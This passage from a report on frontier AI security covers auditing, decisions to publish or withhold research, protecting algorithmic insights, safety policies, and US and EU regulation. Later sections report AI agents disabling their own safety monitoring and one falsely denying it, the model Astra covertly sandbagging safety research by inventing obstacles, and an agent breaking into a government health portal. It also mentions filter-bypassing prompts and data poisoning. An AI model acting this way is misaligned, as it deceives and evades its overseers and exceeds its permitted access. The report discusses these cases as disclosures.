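| Certification run by the industry | Companies that volunteer | Medium to low | Light |
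| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Light |

Mitch and colleagues argue that stricter rules make sense for people who expect AI to cause catastrophes, and lighter ones for people who don't. They rated the four options by their own judgement, because the industries they studied publish too little about their security to show which approach works best. Even so, the government-enforced option looks like the only realistic one against state attackers, since companies could avoid expensive requirements under the other three by not taking part.

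### What an auditor should ask to see

A company can honestly earn a security certificate while its weights remain exposed, because many certificates show that it has a sound process for managing risk but don't test whether a particular attacker could get in. Anthropic, for example, holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its AI management system and admits that it can't stop the most capable states. These facts are consistent because the certificate covers how the company governs its AI.

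The company may also choose which systems the auditor examines, so an audit could cover the product that customers use but leave out the research cluster where staff keep the newest model. The tests can be poor too. Mitch and colleagues cite research on the payment card industry showing that some approved scanning tools missed known flaws, so businesses with serious weaknesses received certificates.

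An auditor who wants to know whether the weights are safe should compare what the company says with records from the live systems.

| Company's claim | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| "We know where every copy is" | The inventory, and an independent search of storage for large files missing from it |
| "Few people have access" | Current permissions taken directly from the system, including those of suppliers, automated accounts and AI agents |
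| "Two people approve each copy" | A log of recent copies matched to their approvals, with the time the second person took to decide |
| "We limit outbound traffic" | A supervised attempt to send out a harmless file of the same size, and a list of every exception |
| "We monitor for insiders" | The share of each kind of traffic that the monitors read, who is exempt, and whether staff noticed a planted test |
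| "We fixed the flaws" | The hired attackers' original report and the results of their second attempt |

Auditors should spend the most time on exceptions to the company's security rules, asking who approved each one, when it ends, and what an attacker could reach by using several together. They also need to return without much notice, because a company can clean up its permissions the week before a scheduled visit.

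The full findings of a security audit would help a thief, so the company has good reason to keep them private. It could still publish the date of the audit, the systems it covered, the class of attacker the auditor considered and the number of serious flaws not yet fixed.

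## Deciding which research to publish and which to keep secret

A developer that secures its model weights can still reveal much of what it knows in research papers. Papers let other scientists check results and build better safeguards, but they can also help a competitor train a stronger model or a criminal misuse one.

### Arguments about openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separately considered openness about source code, data, scientific ideas, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, because their effects differ. He expected more openness to be mostly good for society in the short term, since more people could use existing techniques at little cost. Openness also helps companies recruit, because researchers build their reputations by publishing.

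Bostrom worried most about the last stage of a race to build AI far more capable than people. If all developers know the same techniques, more of them stay close to the leader. A leading developer might need six months to build and test a safety mechanism after the rest of its system works. With a one-year lead, it can stop for six months and remain ahead. If its competitors are only three months behind, it would lose the lead, possibly to a less careful one. A safeguard that made the system slower would cause the same problem. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted no more than two weeks each, and a developer with a small lead could probably stop for that long and stay ahead. Secrecy would matter much more if a developer had to stop for many months.

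Bostrom favoured openness about safety techniques and goals, and wanted outsiders to be able to contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. This advice is hard to follow when one technique improves both safety and capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback did both, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite it as an idea that would have improved every later model trained by anyone who stole it.

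Secrecy can also concentrate power. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, noted that people who work on AI safety disagreed about openness, and that many people had good reason to fear a few developers controlling the most powerful AI. Bostrom agreed that openness makes such control less likely, but saw two complications. When everyone knows the algorithms, the lead goes largely to whoever has the most computing power, which favours those who are already rich. And if only one last discovery is missing, openness could let a small group make it and win the race. Frontier models now need so much computing power that publishing techniques may do little by itself to spread power.

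Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked the narrower question of whether publishing a result helps people who want to misuse AI more than it helps those trying to stop them. Attackers gain most if they are skilled enough to use the result but could not have found it themselves. An idea helps a capable group that lacked it, code helps less skilled people, and trained weights help people who can't afford to train a model. A company can therefore decide separately whether to publish the idea, the code, and the weights.

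Publishing research about a danger helps defenders only if they didn't already know about the danger and can do something about it. Software companies can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user, so security researchers tend to publish flaws after giving the company time to fix them. Locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys.

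Shevlane and Dafoe think many AI dangers resemble the problem with locks. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone, and nobody can quickly stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. But they deliberately left out the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and letting outsiders see what companies are working on. Their conclusion also applies less to flaws in a model that only its developer runs, because the developer can change the model for every user at once.

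### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse on social media, so it released four versions over nine months, from smallest to largest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the results.

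OpenAI released the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, immediately. It released larger versions in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Meanwhile, it gave four research institutions early access to larger versions. Cornell University, for example, studied how easily the model's text fooled people, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model.

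OpenAI found little evidence of misuse. People on public forums discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed limited understanding of the technology, and these discussions had declined by mid-May. OpenAI thought media coverage of the first release had prompted them, which suggests that calling a model too dangerous to release can attract people who want to misuse it. OpenAI also could see little of what governments and skilled criminals were doing. We therefore can't tell whether the delay prevented harm or the model was never very dangerous.

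Students soon rebuilt OpenAI's GPT-2. One in Munich decided not to publish his copy after talking to researchers, while two at Brown University released a similar model, partly to show that replication was feasible. OpenAI had mostly been unable to find out how far along such efforts were. Solaiman and colleagues therefore recommended that AI organisations communicate more about unpublished work, since holding a model back achieves little if another group is about to release one like it. They also found that agreements to share the model took a long time to negotiate, and that each extra partner made a leak more likely.

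A staged release also depends on good security. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service before releasing the weights. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### A procedure for reviewing research

Solaiman and colleagues found it difficult to weigh harms and benefits before publication, and called for better ways to make such decisions. Two later proposals can be combined into a workable procedure. *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) comes from Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (2023), by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, studies how biologists, nuclear scientists and security researchers handle dangerous information.

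The review should start when researchers first propose a project, because they can still change it then. Before any major release, they fill out a questionnaire. In the version by Wasil and colleagues, researchers imagine that publication has led to a catastrophe, such as 1,000 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and explain how that might have happened. If the explanation is somewhat plausible, they should consider other ways to release the work. They also consider how much publication would help the least careful developers, and what would happen if every company released work of this kind.

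Partnership on AI advises researchers to focus on what their own result adds. Otherwise every paper on face recognition will repeat the same warning about surveillance. A small improvement may need only a sentence and a reference to earlier work, while a major advance deserves a full discussion.

The questionnaire then goes to a review board with at least one member from each of the technical safety, governance and security teams. The members skim each paper and quickly clear the harmless ones. For the rest, they have a fixed time, such as two weeks, to recommend one of the following.

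| Option | What the company does | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Publishes the method and results, often with code | Misuse is unlikely, or defenders need the details | The company can't take it back |
| Delay | Publishes everything after a set date or event | A repair is on the way | Managers can keep extending the delay |
| Partial release | Publishes the finding without the steps needed to misuse it | The public needs a warning | Outsiders can't fully check the result |
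| Controlled access | Gives details to chosen researchers, companies or officials | A few people can fix the problem | The company picks its own critics, and any recipient could leak |
| Silence | Keeps a dated private record | The harm could be severe and no defence exists | Nobody outside can find mistakes |

A company can combine these options. When biologists discovered a new strain of bacteria that made a lethal nerve toxin, they left the toxin's genetic sequence out of their paper but shared it with colleagues so that those colleagues could quickly develop an antitoxin.

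Wasil and colleagues also suggest an option between delaying publication and staying silent, which they call responsive release. The researchers write up their finding, add a timestamp and a short explanation of why they are holding it back, and store it in an encrypted private archive. They publish it when another team publishes something similar, though they may also choose to publish it after a set time. The timestamp lets them prove that they made the finding first. Robert Hooke did something similar in the 17th century by publishing his law of springs as an anagram. The drawbacks are that the two teams will probably share the credit, and that somebody has to judge whether their findings are similar enough to trigger the release.

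Wasil and colleagues propose that the board advise and the company's leaders decide, although a company could make the board's decisions binding. Purely advisory boards can still be useful. In 2011 a US government advisory board asked scientists to remove key methods from a paper on making bird flu spread through the air between mammals. The scientists didn't have to comply, and the journal *Science* eventually published the paper. But researchers paused such experiments for about a year, which gave officials time to write new safety rules.

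An advisory board is weaker inside a company, because its members work for the people they advise. They may fear retaliation for opposing a paper that executives want to publish, or for supporting one that executives want to keep secret. An executive who overrules the board should therefore have to give it written reasons and send a copy to the directors responsible for safety.

Under responsive release, researchers can appeal by arguing that the safety benefits of publishing outweigh the risks. A company could let any author or member of the safety team appeal, whether the decision was to publish or to keep the work secret. Someone who took no part in the first decision and has no product to launch should hear the appeal. If the finding concerns a fault in the company's own model, the appeal should go straight to the directors.

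Even a well-designed review can become a formality. Researchers may fill out the questionnaire after they have made up their minds, and managers may feel safer than they should because a form exists. Partnership on AI recommends openly praising people who point out risks in their own work. That would help, because otherwise the researchers who answer most honestly only get their work delayed.

### Two invented cases

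In the first case, researchers find a training method that halves the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computing power language models needed by half about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, the method equals about eight months of the whole field's progress. Publishing it would help every competitor with enough computers, including the careless ones, but would barely help defenders. The board recommends keeping it secret.

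The benefit of keeping a method secret depends on how soon others would find it. If there is a 2% chance each month that another group publishes the method, the secret will last about four years on average, provided nobody leaks it. If the chance is 20%, the average is five months.

Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to choose the publication rule they would like the whole field to follow. They reject the argument that a company might as well publish if another group probably will, because every company could use it and then everyone would publish. Responsive release fits their advice well, because the company waits until another group publishes instead of guessing whether one will.

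In the second case, safety researchers discover a type of prompt that gets past a model's biological-weapons filter. It also works on competitors' models, and fixing the problem will take six weeks. The company should privately tell the other developers and the relevant government officials the same day. After the fix, it should publish what failed and how well the fix works, but leave out the prompts.

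If attackers have a 2% chance each week of finding the weakness themselves, they have about an 11% chance of finding it before the repair is ready. At 20% a week, the chance is about 74%, so secrecy would probably fail. In that case, the company should restrict the affected feature immediately, even if customers complain, and warn the public without revealing the prompts.

| Chance that others find it | Training method | Failed safeguard |
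|---|---|---|
| Low: 2% a month for the method, 2% a week for the safeguard | Keep it secret and review the decision regularly | Tell other developers now; publish after the repair |
| High: 20% a month for the method, 20% a week for the safeguard | Hold it until another group publishes | Tell other developers, restrict the feature and warn the public now; publish the rest after the repair |

If the weakness affects open-weight models, nobody can repair the copies people have already downloaded, so the company should keep the working prompts secret indefinitely but publish the fact that these safeguards fail. Governments and companies that sell synthetic DNA would then know to strengthen their own checks.

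Real companies can only guess at these probabilities, but they can learn to guess better. Each time a board holds back a finding, its members could write down when they expect another group to publish it. The private archive would later show how accurate they were. If other groups usually publish sooner than expected, the board has been overestimating what secrecy achieves.

### Why ideas are harder to protect than weights

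A company that decides to keep a finding secret must also stop it from leaking. A July 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues covers algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. It draws on the judgement of 20 experts and extends RAND's earlier work on model weights.

Unlike weights, an idea may exist in code, documents, messages and several people's heads, and a thief needs access to only one of these. Some very valuable ideas are also short. Workshop participants thought the mechanism behind the transformer, the design modern language models rely on, could have leaked through a casual conversation at a party.

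Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal ideas, in the same nine categories that RAND used for weights. Six are new:

- drawing information out of employees in conversation
- exploiting what former employees know
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- watching or listening from outside the building
- watching or listening from inside it
- corrupting training data so that a model later reveals secrets

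The experts thought even amateurs could carry out some of the 44 attacks, because those attacks depend on mistakes by the company, such as exposed passwords. AI tools add to the danger, because a coding assistant that can read all of a company's code might show one team's secrets to another.

The number of people who know a secret matters a lot. Suppose each person has a 99.5% chance of keeping it, independently of the others. Then:

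chance of a leak = 1 − 0.995ⁿ, where n is the number of people who know

The chance of a leak is about 10% with 20 people, 39% with 100, and 92% with 500. Wasil and colleagues, who devised the example, give 60% for 100 people, but that is roughly the chance that the secret does not leak.

RAND mainly recommends dividing information into compartments that only certain people can access. Its five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, build on each other and are designed to counter the same attackers as its security levels for model weights. The company must also protect the weights.

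| Level | Examples of added measures | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that detects intruders; private AI systems for internal tests | Very small |
| ISL2 | Sensitive work shared only within the teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff; protection for whistleblowers | Small |
| ISL3 | Formal sensitivity labels; a list of approved people for each compartment; no personal devices for AI research | Noticeable |
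| ISL4 | Encryption between compartments; review of employees' publications; strict rules on foreign travel; false information planted to trace leaks | Major |
| ISL5 | Isolated buildings; no remote work on protected ideas; nobody works in more than one top compartment; living quarters on site | Severe |

The experts mostly agreed about the two lowest levels. Those with intelligence backgrounds tended to think soundproofing and shielded rooms were essential for defending against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the cost. RAND doesn't say which ideas deserve protection, so a company needs something like a review board to decide that before it can use the levels sensibly. Applying ISL4 to everything would disrupt a lot of harmless research.

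### What secrecy costs

Compartments are designed to stop researchers from combining ideas from different projects, which is often how they make progress. Safety staff may be affected more than most, because they need to know how a model's training changed to explain why its behaviour changed. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, 2025) that information about safety procedures was "very siloed", and that it was never clear what the company had promised or whether it had kept its word.

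Outside reviewers can't find mistakes in work they never see. This is especially serious for safety research, because other companies may rely on a method that works less well than its inventors believe.

Some security measures also give managers power over critics. At ISL4, a company reviews what its staff publish, sets a social media policy and requires them to report certain relationships. These rules could stop an employee from accidentally revealing a training method, or from warning the public about it. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 had been dealing with outsiders on subjects near the boundary between disclosing confidential information and warning the public.

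A company can reduce these drawbacks by letting a few safety researchers work across compartments, at least below ISL5, and by giving some outside experts long-term permission to check unpublished safety claims. Both measures increase the number of people who could leak a secret. By the arithmetic above, adding five people to a group of 100 raises the chance of a leak from about 39% to 41%, which seems worth accepting to catch a serious mistake.

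### What the main developers do

Google DeepMind used to publish much of its best work, but the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that it had become stricter about what it released. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. DeepMind now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the original transformer paper today, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

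According to joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides Google DeepMind Reportedly Slows Research Publications to Sharpen Competitive Edge*, DeepMind replied that the rules tell researchers early on what they will be able to publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. Early clarity is a benefit, and Partnership on AI also recommends early review. But a company can publish hundreds of minor results and withhold the few that matter, so the number of papers is a poor measure of secrecy.

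Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for human-level AI, resigned in October 2024 and gave limits on what he could publish as one reason. Obsolete's coverage doesn't identify a paper that OpenAI blocked, so it is hard to judge whether the limits were reasonable. Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published research on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up AI progress.

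Companies have also been slow to publish safety information about their products. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro well before its safety report, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, arguing that it was "not a frontier model". Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) adds that Meta's report on its Llama 4 model had about as little detail as the one Google eventually published. British lawmakers asked Google to publish safety evaluations on a set timetable for all future models. This would help because companies couldn't then delay the evaluations until a model was no longer new.

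OpenAI has since published findings that make it look bad. By mid-October 2026, it had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Later that month, it described two more, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

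A November 2026 report, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, was even more awkward for the company. OpenAI staff had noticed Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles when they asked it to help with some safety research. They gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

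The drop was associated with Astra's ethical doubts about the work, which sometimes involved teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many such tasks. Instead, the model did worse work without saying so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. OpenAI also admitted it had not found the exact cause. Other developers can now check their own models for the same problem, which they would have had trouble learning about otherwise.

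These disclosures are good evidence that OpenAI sometimes publishes against its own interest, but they don't show how often it decides not to. Some of the incidents would probably have come out anyway, because other organisations knew about them or the law required a report. Disclosure can also come late. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June 2026, but the government didn't hear about it until September.

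### Telling a safety reason from a commercial one

Companies often withhold information for both commercial and safety reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". OpenAI would have been much clearer if it had given a separate reason for each detail, as Anthropic aims to do for redactions in its risk reports.

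A safety reason for withholding research should include a plausible account of who could do harm with the information and how, and it should cover only the details that person would need. This standard clearly justifies withholding prompts that defeat a bioweapons filter, but usually not the number of times the filter failed.

The results a company holds back are also revealing. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, DeepMind withheld research that showed Google's models performing worse than others. It is hard to see how such a comparison would help an attacker. DeepMind also reportedly held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Safety could be a good reason for that if OpenAI needed time to fix them, but DeepMind would then have told OpenAI privately and published later.

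A company that keeps a danger secret for safety reasons will usually tell the people who can reduce it, including competitors. It will also publish once they have fixed the problem or the information has become common knowledge. If it tells nobody and sets no date for reviewing the decision, its motive is probably commercial.

Commercial secrecy can still benefit the public. Bostrom argues that a careful developer that protects its lead has more time to make its systems safe. But this works only if the developer uses that time for safety work, so a company that makes this argument should say in advance what would cause it to slow down.

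Outsiders can ask for figures on withheld research even though they can't read it. Each year, a developer could publish how many papers its review board examined, how many it delayed or blocked, and whether the main reason was misuse, security or competition. It should also state how many of the blocked papers reported faults in the developer's own models. An embedded evaluator could read a random sample of those and check whether the stated reasons were honest.

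## Turning one company's practice into an industry standard or a law

A developer that publishes yearly figures on the research it withholds sets a good example, but its competitors can ignore it. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, describe four steps by which one company's practice can come to bind a whole industry:

1. Companies try out different practices.
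2. Best practices emerge.
3. Standards bodies draw on them.
4. Legislators write the standards into law.

The steps often overlap. For example, California passed a law on frontier safety policies about two years after the first company document, before an international standard was finished.

### What experts agreed on in 2023

To help with the second step, Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society in April and May 2023 to rate 50 statements about what companies trying to build human-level AI should do. Fifty-one (55.4%) replied. On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each statement.

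The table gives the main results on security and publication. The remaining respondents were neutral or didn't know.

| Companies should... | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Review research for possible harms before publishing it | 98% | 2% |
| Have a plan for security incidents | 97% | 3% |
| Take adequate measures against espionage | 97% | 3% |
| Share information about threats and security incidents with each other | 92% | 0% |
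| Publish the results of outside scrutiny, with some exceptions | 89% | 3% |
| Match security to their models' abilities, eventually equalling intelligence agencies | 88% | 6% |
| Publish the results of internal risk assessments, with some exceptions | 86% | 3% |
| Require at least two people for critical decisions | 84% | 3% |
| Follow information security standards such as ISO 27001 | 78% | 6% |
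| Track every copy of powerful models' weights | 77% | 3% |
| Notify other developers before deploying a powerful model | 42% | 13% |

Company staff were more enthusiastic than academics, with an average rating of 1.54 against 1.16 on a scale from −2 to 2. But only 13 academics took part, and the sample favoured people the researchers already knew.

Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording increased agreement. A company that can stop only hobbyists and one that can stop spies could both call their security measures "adequate". The survey is therefore good evidence that experts agreed on the subjects a standard should cover, but not that they agreed on how strict it should be.

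### How safety policies spread

METR came up with the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. Later that year, the UK government included a version of the idea in its list of nine emerging safety processes. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published policies by December 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the texts.

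| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of deployed models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds that trigger safeguards | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
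| Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

All 12 companies explained how they might change their policies, but a third set no conditions for halting development. Policies with the same elements can also cover very different dangers. Cohere's deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, and discriminatory or insecure outputs, while Anthropic's deals with weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

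The nine elements do not include reviewing research before publication, although almost every expert in the 2023 survey supported it. Companies already have a commercial reason to protect their model weights, but a publication review could delay papers that help them recruit.

Companies have since both tightened and loosened their policies. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, covers harmful manipulation and misalignment as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Meta now names the executive who approves deployments.

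But OpenAI and Anthropic both weakened some of their promises in 2025 by giving themselves more leeway, and in February 2026 Anthropic made some of its strictest measures depend on what its competitors do. METR's comparison predates that last change, so it needs checking against the current texts.

### What California and the EU require

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and then convened a group of experts. In July 2025, state senator Scott Wiener used the group's advice to expand a narrower bill, SB 53, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that Newsom signed the bill on September 29 and that its main provisions took effect on January 1, 2026.

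*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) gives AI company staff a summary of the law and the EU's Code of Practice. The table mostly follows that summary. The EU fines come from the AI Act itself, which the Code helps companies comply with.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers that have used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model, or started to; stricter duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Companies that sign, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI |
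| Dates | In force since January 1, 2026 | Signatories expected to comply from August 2025; enforcement due from August 2026 |
| Safety policy | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Must define measurable levels of risk, including one the model has not reached |
| Security | Large developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights, and do what they describe | Must name the attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and outsiders not working for a state |
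| Outside testing | Large developers must describe how they use third parties | Independent evaluators for new models, unless a model is similarly safe to an earlier one or safer |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU AI Act's safety requirements apply even to companies that don't sign the Code. They cover any developer that has used at least 10^25 operations to train a model available in the EU, unless the European AI Office exempts it. Meta did not sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies.

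For a company with $20 billion in turnover, a fine of 3% would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the office a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

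Signatories of the EU Code have two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They must explain the root cause, update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The EU requires a company to report the theft of a model's weights within five days even if nobody is hurt, while California requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. This is a serious gap in California's law, because authorities would want to know about a stolen model before anyone used it. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law didn't cover OpenAI's Hugging Face incident either, and that Wiener considers this a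 mistake.

SB 53 lets California fine a large developer for breaking its own safety policy, but leaves the developer to decide how strict that policy is. Each promise therefore carries a legal risk, and a cautious lawyer might advise making fewer. Anthropic loosened its policy the month after the law took effect, though it gave a different reason and the timing doesn't prove a connection. The EU Code reduces the incentive to promise less by setting some minimums. For example, its requirement to defend against insiders goes further than the SL2 security level that Google DeepMind recommended in 2025 for some dangerous models.

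Both sets of rules use a threshold of computing power to decide which developers to cover. If algorithms keep improving as fast as they did between 2012 and 2023, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take only an eighth as many in two years. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model without coming under California's law. Legislators can prevent this by letting a regulator update the threshold or by adding a test of what the model can do.

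Other states have followed California. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to SB 53, but with more detailed safety policies and a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

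### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The federal government has preferred voluntary agreements. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they don't hack other systems.
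2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure the company acts on them.

Some signatories would have to change a lot to comply. In July, the Future of Life Institute had found no board risk committee in the published frameworks of Google DeepMind or xAI.

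The Accord leaves most of the details open. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. It also sets no deadlines for the four layers, doesn't define "independent" and doesn't require anyone to publish what auditors find. Anthropic's arrangement with METR and OpenAI's much narrower pilots could both count as the third layer. None of the layers explicitly covers the theft of model weights or the review of research before publication.

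The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they could still fill these gaps. But the Accord creates no legal duties, and Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Dario Amodei called the agreement only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

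In August, the White House and leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary framework that lets the government examine a model for up to 30 days before release. The public can read the Accord, but the administration did not plan to publish this framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, cites a person familiar with the briefing who said the framework did not clearly define which models were "state-of-the-art" or a national-security risk. Smaller developers worried that customers would prefer "government-approved" models from the large companies that had taken part.

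### Ways to promote a standard

People who want other companies to adopt a practice can choose among several methods. The table gives rough judgements of each.

| Method | Speed | Reach | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model text | Weeks or months | Anyone who wants to use it | None until someone adopts it |
| Industry body | Months or years | Its members | Weak, because members can leave |
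| Government purchasing | Months or years | Companies that want the contract | Strong while the contract lasts |
| Insurance | Months, usually at renewal | Companies that need cover | Moderate, through prices and refused claims |
| Investors | Weeks during a funding round, slower afterwards | Companies that need capital | Moderate; strongest before the money changes hands |
| Public pressure | Days or weeks | Companies that care about their reputation | Weak, because attention fades |
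| Legislation | Usually years | Every company the law covers | Strong if the regulator has enough staff |

Model text is usually the place to start, because people using the other methods need something specific to ask for. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts general risk standards from the US standards institute NIST and the international body ISO for developers of large AI models. It recommends, for example, that companies set limits on unacceptable risk and check them before each major decision to proceed. Barrett, Newman and colleagues also tested the guidance on existing models and mapped it to the EU AI Act and the Seoul commitments, so a company can see how much of the work it has already done.

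A rule's wording should let an outsider tell whether a company has complied. "Adequate measures against espionage" would be almost useless in a contract. A better clause would name the class of attacker the company must defend against, and require outside specialists to try each year to steal a harmless file the same size as the model weights and send their results to the board. A clause on publication could require someone outside the project to review each paper within two weeks.

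A large customer can then put the text in a contract without waiting for a legislature. But government purchasing terms won't bind a developer that doesn't want government work. Insurers have little experience of AI catastrophes to base prices on, and the worst losses could exceed what any insurer could pay. Insurance is therefore better suited to ordinary security breaches.

Investors have the most influence just before they pay. Basu notes that in September OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding. Anyone considering providing a large share of that money could have made an independent security audit a condition of investing.

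Public pressure can work quickly. Press coverage in 2024 led OpenAI to release most former employees from agreements not to criticise it. But the company under pressure usually chooses the remedy, so campaigners do better if they propose a written commitment for it to sign.

Prosecutors can also encourage a practice without a new law. On December 3, 2026, the US Justice Department announced guidance for prosecutors on judging the compliance programmes of companies that build or use AI. It emphasises continuous monitoring, independent testing and limits on what AI can do without approval, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026). A company under investigation would be better off if it already had these controls.

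### How antitrust law limits cooperation

Competitors that set a safety standard together risk breaking antitrust law. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts could see a joint promise to slow AI development as an agreement to limit output or innovation. A law that protects some joint research gives competitors only partial protection.

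On September 18, 2026, four paying subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, publicly supported Amodei's call for a slowdown on the day he published it. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

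The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed with one another, and public statements of support are weak evidence of that. Even so, a suit like this could make company lawyers nervous about useful cooperation.

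Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

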